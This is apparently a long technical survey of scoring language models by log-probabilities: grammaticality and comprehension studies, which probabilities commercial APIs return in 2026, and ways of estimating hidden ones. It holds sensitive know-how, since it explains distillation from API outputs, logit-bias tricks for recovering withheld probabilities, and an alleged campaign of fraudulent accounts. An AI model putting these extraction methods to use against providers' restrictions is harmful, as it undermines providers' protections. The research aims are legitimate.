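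A related dispute concerns comprehension. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) asked seven models questions about short statements and found that people did better than the models. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) repeated the human part with 120 people. In one item, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the question is "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer is no, although in real life people who kiss someone are often kissed back. Forty percent of the questions concerned actions that are often returned, such as kissing, hugging and greeting.

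Half the participants could look back at the statement while answering, and half could not:

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, original study | 90% |
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon 180B Chat | 76% |
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |

Whether GPT-4 and Falcon beat people depends on whether people were allowed to reread. Goldberg and colleagues regard the version without rereading as the more natural test of comprehension, and in that version GPT-4 and Falcon did better than people. But a transformer has the whole prompt available while it answers, which is closer to being able to reread. If the version with rereading is the fair comparison, people beat GPT-4 and Falcon, but not o1, a newer OpenAI model that got everything right.

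Goldberg and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities that Llama 2 70B gave to the expected and unexpected answers after each question. The expected answer was more probable on every item. They present this as support for Hu and Levy's view, but the probabilities were for answers, so the model still had to process the question. They also reread the models' longer answers and judged that 25% of the original grades for those answers were too harsh or wrong.

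Their last check used seven sentences from the opening of the original article. The 120 participants rated them from 1 to 7, and their average ratings contradicted the article's judgments on six. They gave "The key to the drawers are on the table" 4.71, which is on the acceptable side of the scale. GPT-4o rated new sentences of the same types twice, first with the instructions given to people and then as "professional linguists would". Its rating for the counterpart of "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which is technically grammatical, rose from 2 to 7. Its ratings as a linguist agreed with the article on five of the seven. GPT-4o could apply either standard, so a single question about grammaticality would have shown only one.

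### Prompting as behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan argue that a language model is a probability distribution and doesn't answer questions by itself. They say only a complete system can be evaluated, meaning a model combined with a prompt and a decoding method, much as programmers measure a program's speed on particular hardware. They therefore reject the idea of a prompt-free score that shows what the model alone can do. On this view, davinci3's 55.6% belongs to the system made up of davinci3, one question and default sampling, and the different behaviour under the C and N instruction belongs to another system.

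They treat sensitivity to wording as useful evidence rather than a nuisance. McCoy and colleagues tested a model on a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. The model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, much better than other shifts. A tester who tried only a shift of 13 would have credited the model with a general skill. Varying the prompt showed that the skill was limited and suggested that it came from examples on the internet.

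Holtzman and Tan accept output probabilities as legitimate evidence. Their defense of prompting is aimed mainly at researchers who prefer to study a model's internal workings. They also concede that prompting reveals little about small models and nothing about models without basic language understanding. Sentence probabilities have the clearest advantage for those models.

They are less convincing when they say that better results from a better prompt simply show what the system can do, because a tester who tries many prompts can find a good score by luck. A model guessing on 80 sentences has about a 5% chance of getting at least 60% right with one prompt. If the tester tries 20 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 60% is about 60%. The tester can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on one set of sentences and reporting the score on another.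 Failure is harder to interpret, because an untried prompt might have worked.

### Three questions about one model

The two groups in the PNAS exchange disagree partly about whether the models are competent and partly about what "competence" means. Hu and colleagues measured what the learned distribution contains, while Dentella and colleagues measured what the models could report. Neither group counted the errors in the models' own writing, which would show what the models do in use. The word "competence" covers all three, so each group could treat its own result as the answer.

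| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Does the learned distribution favour the grammatical form? | Probabilities of matched sentences |
| Can the model report the difference? | Prompted answers, with several wordings and both orders |
| Does the model follow the rule in use? | Text it writes for ordinary tasks |

A model could learn subject-verb agreement without learning what the word *grammatical* means. Suppose a developer deletes every passage containing *grammatical*, *grammar* or a related word, and trains a base model on the rest. The remaining text still has many plural subjects with plural verbs, so the model could learn to give *are* a probability of 0.20 and *is* 0.05 after "The keys to the cabinet". Probability scoring would detect this difference. Asking the model whether the sentence is grammatical would reveal nothing about agreement, because the word never appeared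 in its training data.

A tester could supply new words in the prompt, labeling some well-formed sentences *blick* and some scrambled ones *dax*, then ask for the label of each cabinet sentence. The examples should contain no agreement errors, or they might teach the rule being tested. If the model labels the version with *is* as *dax*, it can report the distinction and lacked only the vocabulary. If it fails, the tester should check that it can learn labels for something easy, such as whether a sentence mentions an animal. If it passes this check but still can't label the cabinet sentences, its predictions reflect a preference that it can't report in this format. Dentella and colleagues would have good reason to say this falls short of a speaker's knowledge.

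With those probabilities, the model would sometimes write *is* under sampling but never under greedy decoding. Whether it makes the error therefore depends on the decoding setting, which changes neither its weights nor its sentence probabilities.

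## Which probabilities an API returns

To score a sentence, a tester needs the log-probability of every token in it. If every word and the full stop take one token each, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." requires ten numbers, and the version with *is* requires another ten. A company could supply these numbers without releasing the model's weights, because its computers already process every prompt before the model replies. Outsiders can therefore score sentences with a closed-weights model, but only if the API returns these numbers.

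### Levels of access

The table lists six levels of access, from least to most, and applies them to the cabinet sentences. As before, the example uses invented probabilities of 0.20 for *are* and 0.05 for *is* after "The keys to the cabinet".

| What the tester receives | Comparing *are* with *is* at the verb | Scoring both whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | No probabilities, only the word the model chose | No |
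| Text and the probability of each generated token | 0.20 if the model writes *are*, 0.05 if it writes *is*, neither if it writes *were* | Only if the model happens to write both |
| The same, plus the most probable alternatives at each position | Both, if both words are on the list | Only if the model happens to write both |
| The probability of each token in a supplied text | Both, from two requests | Yes |
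| The full distribution at each position of a supplied text | Both, from one request | Yes |
| The weights | Both | Yes |

A single generated token can show which of two words the model gave a higher probability. If the model writes *are* under greedy decoding, the tester knows that *are* was more probable than *is*, but not by how much. If it writes *were*, the tester doesn't learn which of the two was more probable.

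A list of alternatives usually shows which verb is more probable. If the list includes *are* but not *is*, then *is* can be no more probable than the last word listed, and only the size of the margin is unknown. But the list doesn't cover the rest of the sentence. In the earlier example, the margin shrank from 1.39 at the verb to 0.89 once *on the table* was included, and the list would show only the 1.39. The list helps even less with pairs that differ in several places, such as White and Arase's sentences about the supergirl and the widower. Testers can recover some of the missing values with many separate requests.

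The probabilities of a supplied text are enough to compute nearly every score described so far, including total log-probability, perplexity, bits per byte and the ranking of candidate answers. SLOR also requires word frequencies, and Holtzman and colleagues' correction for surface-form competition requires one more request per answer.

Only a few purposes require the full distribution. One is the correction for leading spaces, which sums the probabilities of all tokens that can begin a new word. With the weights, a tester can also read the model's hidden states, as the probing studies did, and repeat a measurement years later on exactly the same model.

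### Output probabilities in a chat

Most commercial APIs that return log-probabilities do so only for text the model has generated. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for its chat interface, notes that developers can add up the log-probabilities to score a whole output. The calculation is the same as for a sentence log-probability, but it applies to words the model generated in reply to a message.

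The tutorial illustrates the difference with a prompt telling GPT-4o mini to act as an autocomplete program and finish a sentence. For "My least favorite TV show is", the most probable first tokens of the reply were *My* (61.9%), *one* (17.8%) and *the* (5.1%). The model was most likely to restart the sentence, which is a sensible way to answer the request, but *My* would be a very odd next word in the sentence itself. For "My least favorite TV show", *is* and *My* tied at 49.25% each.

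A tester who asked a chat model to complete "The keys to the cabinet" could have the same trouble, with much of the probability going to *The*. The ratio between *are* and *is* might still be informative, but it would describe a prompted answer, the model's response to a request to complete a sentence.

Output probabilities suit the choice question much better, because "1" and "2" are both likely to be on the list of alternatives. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, gives a similar example in which a Google Gemini model classifies a lukewarm comment about a restaurant. The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for *Neutral*, −4.8219 for *Positive* and −5.6293 for *Negative*, or about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. A tester can compare "1" with "2" in the same way, presenting the sentences in both orders.

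### The interface that scored supplied text

OpenAI once let outsiders score any text on models whose weights it never released. Its older interface, Completions, takes a "freeform text string" as input instead of a list of chat messages. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes the two settings that made scoring possible. The *echo* setting returns the prompt along with the continuation, and *logprobs* adds log-probabilities, with up to five alternatives at each position. A tester could switch both on, send "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." as the prompt, request no new text, and add up the log-probabilities returned.

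OpenAI withdrew this access in stages. In July 2023, it labelled the Completions interface "legacy" and announced that it had no plans to release new public models there. In October 2023, at short notice, it stopped returning prompt log-probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a post-trained model on that interface, but continued to return them for two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Its December 2023 tutorial showed log-probabilities for the chat models, but only for generated tokens and with at most five alternatives for each. The maximum is now 20, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, and the log-probabilities still cover only the output.

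In January 2024, OpenAI removed several older completion models, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which are called davinci2 and davinci3 in the PNAS exchange. The letter by Hu, Mahowald and colleagues relies on sentence probabilities from those two models, and nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat those measurements.

The last three Completions models were gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed for shutdown on September 28, 2026. By November 18 they were no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead. The *echo* setting is still documented, but its documentation lists no other models, so it appears that no available model can use it.

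### What providers return in late 2026

Reasoning models brought further restrictions. OpenAI lets developers choose how much many of its models reason before answering, and the lowest setting on some of them is *none*. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model returned log-probabilities only at this setting. Requesting them at any other setting, or from the original GPT-5 models at any setting, produced an error.

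OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule for the next generation. A developer can request log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which can run with reasoning off, but not from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which cannot. OpenAI's *Changelog* also states that GPT-6 Astra does not support log-probabilities, and *Using GPT-6.2* says the same of the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

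Developers can use Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* marks the log-probability settings "Ignored" and the corresponding response field "Always empty". A request for log-probabilities therefore succeeds but returns an ordinary answer without them, so a careless tester could collect thousands of replies before noticing. The documentation directs developers to Anthropic's own interface for some other missing features, such as prompt caching, but not for log-probabilities.

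Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. Dong's announcement uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and describes the log-probability of each token the model chose, along with 1 to 20 alternatives. The best evidence for later models is a thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, in which J_Kvt reported that the feature worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models. A reply confirmed that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and described this as intended. It is unclear from the reply what Gemini 4 returns.

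| Models | Log-probabilities of generated tokens | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | None | November 25, 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | None | November 25, 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | November 25, 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | None | Early December 2026 |
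| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash, on Vertex AI | Yes, with 1 to 20 alternatives | July 2025 |
| Google Gemini 3 series | None, according to the forum reply | Undated |

None of this documentation describes a way to get the log-probabilities of text the tester supplies, so probability scoring in the strict sense is unavailable for the models in the table. Testers can compare the probabilities of answer labels on some of these models, but not on OpenAI's most capable ones.

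OpenAI is also retiring older models that return output probabilities. It plans to shut down GPT-4o, which the tutorial uses, on January 14, 2027, and GPT-5.1 on April 1.

Some providers have also restricted the settings that make written answers repeatable. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol do not accept a temperature setting. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error for any temperature below 1 through the compatible interface. Testers therefore can't request greedy decoding from these models, so a single answer may depend partly on chance.

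### Access that changes without notice

Users' reports suggest that access has been less stable than the documentation implies. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when asked for two or more. Those two models still returned the log-probability of the token they had generated, but the choice question requires the probabilities of both "1" and "2". According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun returning 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

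Gemini users report similar surprises. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, several say that log-probabilities stopped working overnight on the Gemini 2.5 models but still worked on the 2.0 models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user says they had been getting them from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the service began rejecting the requests.

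Whether an API returns log-probabilities can depend as much on the interface as on the model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin requested log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface and got an error. A reply confirmed that this interface did not support them.

These are individual reports, and some of the failures may have been temporary faults. Even so, a tester should record the date, the interface and the reasoning setting along with the model's name, and save the raw probabilities, because the same request may not work a month later.

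### Open-weight models on somebody else's computers

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which decides what to return. Anyscale's *Output log probabilities*, an older guide from one such company, describes log-probabilities for generated tokens with up to five alternatives, and excludes two of the Llama 2 chat models. LangChain, which makes software for connecting programs to language models, documents a similar setting for Together, another host, that covers "each token generation step". These settings have the same limitation as OpenAI's chat interface, even though anyone may download the models.

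Testers who run the model themselves don't have this limitation. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, the *prompt_logprobs* setting returns the log-probabilities of the prompt's tokens, much as *echo* once did. Testing software such as lm-evaluation-harness can also compute them directly from the model's logits.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, is hard to run because of its size. Even compressed to half a byte each, its roughly three trillion parameters would take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than the memory of a single graphics processor. A research group that can't afford to buy the machines, or rent them for a few hours, may have to use a host that returns only output probabilities, and would then find the model little easier to score than a closed one.

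### Why providers might withhold probabilities

OpenAI's guides to GPT-5.2, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 list the restrictions without explaining them, and the reply on Google's forum says the change was intended but gives no reason. The explanations below are therefore inferences.

One likely reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers do this legitimately with their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy a model cheaply. Probabilities make the copying more efficient. Suppose the stronger model (the teacher) generates *are* after "The keys to the cabinet". A copy (the student) trained on that text learns from a single word, and its training loss at that position is:

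−log P_student(are)

If the teacher's full distribution is available, the student can learn from every possible next word at once:

−Σ P_teacher(v) × log P_student(v), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

The first loss, averaged over many samples drawn at temperature 1, equals the second. The copier can therefore get the same information from text alone, but only by collecting many samples. If the API returns the distribution, one request shows that *are* should have a probability of 0.20 and *is* 0.05. A list of 20 alternatives gives only part of the distribution, usually the most probable part.

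A provider couldn't avoid this by returning only a total for each sentence. If the total for "The keys to the cabinet" is −20.0 and the total for "The keys to the cabinet are" is −21.6, subtracting the first from the second gives a log-probability of −1.6 for *are*, or a probability of about 0.20. Anyone who sent enough requests could find the probability of any token this way.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation concerns training on Claude's outputs and does not show why Anthropic's API omits log-probabilities. If the accusation is right, it suggests that withholding probabilities makes copying harder but does not prevent it, since text alone can be enough.

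Token probabilities can also reveal facts about a model's design that its developer would prefer to keep private.

In October 2023, OpenAI stopped returning the probabilities of supplied text, but by December its chat models were returning the probabilities of generated text, along with those of alternative tokens. Distillation doesn't easily explain this change, because the new probabilities are at least as useful to someone copying a model. Developers at the time suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to prevent uses specific to supplied text. An outsider could submit a copyrighted passage and check whether the model gave it a suspiciously high probability, a possible sign that the passage was in the training data. A company could build a detector for machine-written essays. Customers could score the same text every day and notice when OpenAI had changed the model. These suggestions fit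 the sequence better, but they are guesses, and OpenAI may have just been winding down an old interface.

There may also be a technical reason to withhold log-probabilities when a model reasons before answering. An API could report the probability of the answer "1" only given the chain of reasoning the model wrote, not averaged over all the chains it might have written. If the model settles on the first sentence by the end of that chain, the reported probability will be close to 1, however uncertain the model was at the start. A developer could easily mistake this number for the model's confidence in its answer. This may be why GPT-5.2 returned log-probabilities only with reasoning off, although a wish to protect the reasoning from copying would also explain the restriction.

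Providers may also have stopped returning prompt probabilities partly because of cost. To start a reply, a server needs the next-token distribution only after the prompt's last token, but to score the prompt it needs one after nearly every token, and each takes an extra calculation over the whole vocabulary. Providers also store intermediate results for prompts that customers send repeatedly (OpenAI now offers to keep them for up to 12 hours). Unless a provider stored the scores too, it would have to repeat some of the stored computation to return them. But scoring a text takes far less computing than generating one of the same length, so cost alone is a weak reason to withdraw a feature that already worked.

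## Whether the missing probabilities can be estimated

A tester can estimate the probability that an API-only model gives a particular one-word answer by collecting enough replies. Estimating the probability of a whole sentence takes either an impossible number of samples or an interface that lets the model continue text the tester wrote, and Anthropic has removed that option from its newer models.

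### Counting replies

To estimate the probability p that a model's next word is *are*, a tester can send the same request N times at a temperature of 1 and count how often *are* comes back. The count divided by N estimates p, with this standard error (the typical size of the error):

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Suppose the model gives *are* a probability of 0.20 and *is* a probability of 0.05. In 1,000 samples, *are* would appear about 200 times and *is* about 50 times, and the estimated probabilities would have standard errors of 0.013 and 0.007. The estimated difference in log-probability would be about 1.39, with a standard error of 0.16, so the tester could be confident that the model favours *are*. Sampling works even better for a choice question because nearly every reply is "1" or "2".

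A log-probability of −40 is ordinary for a ten-token sentence. It corresponds to a probability of about 4 × 10^−18, so the sentence would appear about once in 2 × 10^17 samples. Drawing that many at a million samples a second would take more than 7,000 years, and a single appearance would still give a very poor estimate. The table shows how many samples are needed to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the probability.

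| Probability | Expected count in 1,000 samples | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 1,900 |
| 0.001 | 1 | about 100,000 |
| 4 × 10^−18 | almost certainly 0 | about 2 × 10^19 |

Counting can't even rank two such sentences, because both counts would be zero. *HyPER* (2026), a method for choosing among sampled answers to reasoning problems, has a milder form of this problem. A rare answer's count is almost always zero, which makes the estimate unstable, so the method considers only the best-supported answers. Katz mentions repeated sampling as an option for closed models, but notes that it is less efficient than scoring a text in one pass.

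The samples also have to come from the distribution the tester wants to measure. Lowering the temperature or discarding improbable tokens changes the frequencies. Anthropic limits these settings in newer Claude models, but that doesn't matter here if the defaults leave the model's distribution unchanged.

A watermark could also distort the estimates. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries one on some platforms. Many text watermarks influence which tokens the software picks. If this one does, the counts may not match the model's own probabilities. A tester who collects samples over several weeks also has to assume that the provider hasn't changed the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which develops a test for such changes, treats one API at two different times as potentially two different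 systems.

### Building a sentence token by token

A sentence's probability is tiny because it is the product of many token probabilities, but most of these are large enough to estimate by sampling. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, each with a log-probability of −4, or a probability of about 0.018. If the tester can make the model continue from any point in the sentence, sampling the next token about 5,400 times at each position will estimate each probability to within about 10%. This takes 54,000 requests in total and estimates the sentence's log-probability of −40 with a standard error of about 0.3. Sampling whole sentences would take about 2 × 10^18 requests to reach the same accuracy.

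*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proposes this procedure for Gemini and Claude. The procedure samples several next tokens at each position, calculates the share that match the actual text, and averages the negative logarithms of those shares to estimate the log-perplexity. If a token never appears among the samples, its estimated probability is zero and the log-perplexity becomes infinite. Real sentences often contain such tokens. Accurately estimating the probability of an unusual name that occurs one time in 100,000 would take about ten million samples at that position alone.

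Minimal pairs reduce the work because the probability of their shared beginning cancels in the comparison. For the cabinet sentences, the tester can start at the verb and needs samples at only nine positions, one for the verb and four in each sentence for *on*, *the*, *table* and the full stop.

Some uses need much less precise estimates. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another, which only requires ranking many texts roughly by probability. In an experiment on OLMo 7B, taking up to 16 samples after each 16-token prefix produced a ranking that correlated highly with the real one. Sixteen samples would be too few to judge a single pair reliably, since a verb with a probability of 0.05 has a 44% chance of never appearing in them.

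### Which providers continue a supplied text

Token-by-token estimation depends on prefilling the model's reply with the start of the sentence, which some providers allow. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes a setting that makes the model continue a reply the caller has begun. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes a similar setting. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* also lets the caller supply the reasoning that comes before the reply.

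Anthropic used to allow prefilling as long as extended thinking, its name for reasoning before the reply, was off. An Anthropic guide from that period says that a prefill cannot end in a space, but this causes no trouble here because most tokenizers attach the space to the next word. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude models from version 4.6 onwards now return an error when a request ends with a prefilled reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only current model covered by that guide that is older than version 4.6.

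Anthropic suggests that people who used prefilling to resume an interrupted reply instead quote the end of the reply in a new message and ask Claude to continue. A tester could quote "The keys to the cabinet" in the same way, but the frequencies of the continuations would then describe Claude's answers to a prompt, as in OpenAI's autocomplete example.

Even true prefilling changes the context, because the prefix comes inside a chat template, usually after a user's message. In DeepSeek's example, the user asks for a sorting program and the prefix is the marker that opens a block of Python code. A tester scoring the cabinet sentence would have to choose a user message, and the estimated probability of *are* would depend on that message, the template and any hidden system prompt. Both sentences in a pair would share this context, so the comparison between them is fair, but it tests the model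 as a chat assistant. The estimate is therefore not comparable with another model's score for plain text.

### Reading a truncated list

If the API returns the 20 most probable tokens at each position, one request can replace thousands of samples for estimating a token's probability, as long as that token is on the list. If it isn't, the list gives only an upper limit. Suppose the listed probabilities add up to 0.97 and the lowest is 0.002. An unlisted token's probability can't exceed either the remaining 0.03 or the lowest listed probability, so it is at most 0.002.

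If a sentence has even one unlisted token, its total log-probability has no lower bound. Suppose the other nine tokens have a combined log-probability of −22. The unlisted token's log-probability is at most −6.2, so the total is at most −28.2. With the same list, the total would be −31.2 if the token's probability were 10^−4 and −42.7 if it were 10^−9.

The upper limit is still enough to rank some pairs. If every token in the other sentence is listed and its total is −25, that sentence is certainly more probable, but if its total is −30, the ranking is unknown. If each sentence has an unlisted token after the point where they diverge, neither total has a lower bound, and the lists alone can't rank them.

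*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, used this limit to fill gaps. When an answer label was missing from the list, the paper gave it the largest probability it could have had, then rescaled the labels' probabilities to sum to 1. The error is small if the other labels are probable. With sentences, the same substitution could overestimate the probability of a sentence with a missing token but never underestimate it, which could reverse the ranking of two sentences.

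Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, showed how to recover unlisted tokens exactly if the API accepts a logit bias, a number that the caller adds to a chosen token's logit. A large enough bias b pushes the token onto the list with a new probability, p′, and the tester can undo the effect of the bias:

p = p′e^(−b) / (p′e^(−b) + 1 − p′)

For example, a bias of 10 raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.688, and putting 0.688 into the formula gives back 0.0001. A tester could reconstruct the full distribution by repeating this for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI stopped this by returning the probabilities as they were before the bias.

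A tester can also use a logit bias to measure a margin from text alone. The tester adds the same large bias to *are* and *is*, so that the model always writes one of them, and then adds an extra amount to *is*. Under greedy decoding, the output switches from *are* to *is* when this extra amount passes 1.39, which is the log-probability margin. By halving the range of possible values with each request, the tester can narrow it from 10 to 0.01 in ten requests. This method needs greedy decoding as well as a logit bias, but OpenAI accepts a temperature setting on its GPT-6 models only when reasoning is off.

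### Asking the model, or scoring with another one

If a tester asks a model how likely it is to write *are* after "The keys to the cabinet", the number it gives is a generated answer, and Song and colleagues found no sign that models' answers draw on their own sentence probabilities. Nobody outside the company could check the number without the probability it is supposed to replace.

Scoring the text with an open-weight model, called a proxy or surrogate, gives the proxy's exact log-probability rather than the API-only model's, which is enough for some tasks. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) used Qwen2 0.5B to help detect text written by six much larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Detection worked only slightly worse on the closed models than on the two open-weight ones. The paper explains that the proxy only has to measure how predictable the text is to a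 competent language model, so this result doesn't show that the proxy's probabilities match those of GPT-5.4.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well the answer probabilities of open and closed models match. They asked eleven models 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose APIs returned the probabilities of the answers. For each question, they computed the log-odds, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's log-odds explained by a straight-line fit to another model's. Between open and closed models, r² ranged from 0.10 to 0.85, with a median of 0.67.

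Much of that agreement comes from both models getting the answer right. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all the questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 among questions with the same correct answer. The lower figures are more relevant to minimal pairs, because the tester already knows which sentence is grammatical and wants to know how strongly the closed model prefers it in one pair compared with another.

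Chlenski and colleagues also removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and recorded how the log-odds changed. The median r² between open and closed models for these changes was 0.40, so the models often reached the same answer while depending on different parts of the prompt. All these figures are for prompted answers, and the models' sentence probabilities could match much more or less closely. The study had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because they return no log-probabilities, so this method cannot validate a proxy for the models where one is most needed.

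*DALD* (2024) trains the proxy on text the closed model has written, to bring its probabilities closer to the closed model's. This is distillation from text alone. The expected loss is lowest when the two models' next-token distributions are equal, so perfect training on unlimited text would reproduce the closed model's distribution. But the tester doesn't know what the lowest possible loss is, because it equals the entropy of the closed model's distribution, a measure of how unpredictable its text is. The tester therefore can't tell whether a loss of 2.0 comes from a poor copy or from text that is hard to predict.

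This training is also least informative about ungrammatical sentences, which make up half of every minimal pair. A closed model seldom writes "The keys to the cabinet is", so its text provides little evidence of how low a probability it assigns to *is*, and almost no evidence of what it would write next. The proxy's scores for ungrammatical sentences would therefore still depend largely on its original training.

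### The probability of an answer after hidden reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is an average over every chain of reasoning it could write. Suppose that in 80% of its chains a model correctly identifies the subject as *keys* and then answers "1" with probability 0.99. In the other 20% it goes wrong and answers "1" with probability 0.10. The overall probability of "1" is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 0.81. An API that returned the probability of the answer token would return 0.99 or 0.10, depending on the chain, and never 0.81. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the probability of an answer at every point in the chain, given the reasoning so far. In this example, it starts at 0.81 and ends at either 0.99 or 0.10.

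An outsider can estimate the 0.81 without seeing any reasoning. Each reply comes from one randomly sampled chain, so the share of replies that say "1" is an unbiased estimate. With 1,000 replies, its standard error is about 0.012. The method is the same as for a one-word answer without reasoning, but each sample costs more because the model has to write a whole chain.

With an open-weight model, a tester can sample reasoning chains and average the answer's probability after each one. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) chooses between answers by this average, so an answer can win with moderate support from many chains. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that when an answer has only one correct wording, reading its probability after each chain gives a less noisy estimate than sampling the answer. When an answer has many correct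 wordings, they prefer to sample answers and check them.

The average has to come before the logarithm. In the example, averaging the log-probabilities over the chains gives −0.47, which corresponds to a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.81. A few chains that lead to the wrong answer pull the average of the logarithms down sharply. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, show how much this matters in practice. They trained two small models on mathematics problems, rewarding either the probability or the log-probability of the correct answer, and estimated its log-probability per token from one chain and from 32:

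| Model | Reward | One chain | 32 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probability | −1.97 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Probability | −1.77 | −1.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Log-probability | −0.79 | −0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Log-probability | −0.44 | −0.39 |

Even the estimates from 32 chains are too low on average, though they approach the true value as the number of chains grows. The gap is smaller with the log-probability reward, which heavily penalizes any chain that gives the correct answer almost no probability.

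None of this gives a sentence log-probability in the usual sense, because a bare sentence follows no question and so there is no reasoning to average over. When a tester scores "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" on an open-weight reasoning model, the token probabilities are computed directly from the text, without the reasoning the model generates when people use it. Zhou and colleagues likewise distinguish an answer's probability averaged over reasoning from the probability the same model gives it without reasoning.

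A tester could invent a question, such as a request for a sentence about keys, and average the sentence's probability over the chains of reasoning that follow. The result would mostly depend on how often the model mentions a cabinet and a table. It is also unclear whether reasoning makes a given long text easier to predict. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded Llama for the log-probability it assigned to written proofs, its reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about nine. It then predicted the proofs no better than a version trained to write them directly.

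The same distinction applies to closed models that let developers turn reasoning off. Log-probabilities from GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off describe that mode, and its answers after reasoning may be different. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 have no such setting. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 still answers easy questions directly, so replies to the same question could include some with reasoning and some without. The frequencies of these replies estimate how the whole system answers, with both kinds mixed in whatever proportion the model produces.

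## How evaluations handle models without probabilities

Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to texts that the tester supplies, but the leading commercial APIs don't return these probabilities. Researchers using such a benchmark can leave out models like GPT-5 and Claude, score only those models by a different method, or ask every model questions instead of comparing probabilities. Each approach appears in published evaluations, and the choice affects what the results mean.

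### Leaving closed models out

Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, tested whether a language model prefers the descriptions that an informative speaker would choose. Suppose a room contains a small red desk, a small yellow desk and a large red chair. Somebody who says "the red one" probably means the desk, because "the chair" would have been a simpler way to pick out the chair. The Rational Speech Act framework turns this reasoning into a score for each possible description. Jian and Siddharth compared these scores with the probabilities the model gave the same descriptions.

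Jian and Siddharth needed scores for 386,510 descriptions across 2,940 test items. Software had built 298,200 of these descriptions from rules, and some described the wrong piece of furniture, which a good model would seldom do. Descriptions that a model never writes can't be scored from its generated text. Jian and Siddharth therefore used Llama 3 8B Instruct, noting that few popular models are open-source and provide the values they needed.

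Overall, the model's rankings agreed fairly well with the theory's, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 for one version of the theory and 0.61 for another. The correlations were lower among descriptions the model generated itself, ranging from about −0.25 to 0.50. Jian and Siddharth found no clear evidence that language models are good pragmatic speakers. They tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, although their title is a question about language models in general. They suggest testing GPT models next, but their method doesn't work through an interface that returns only text.

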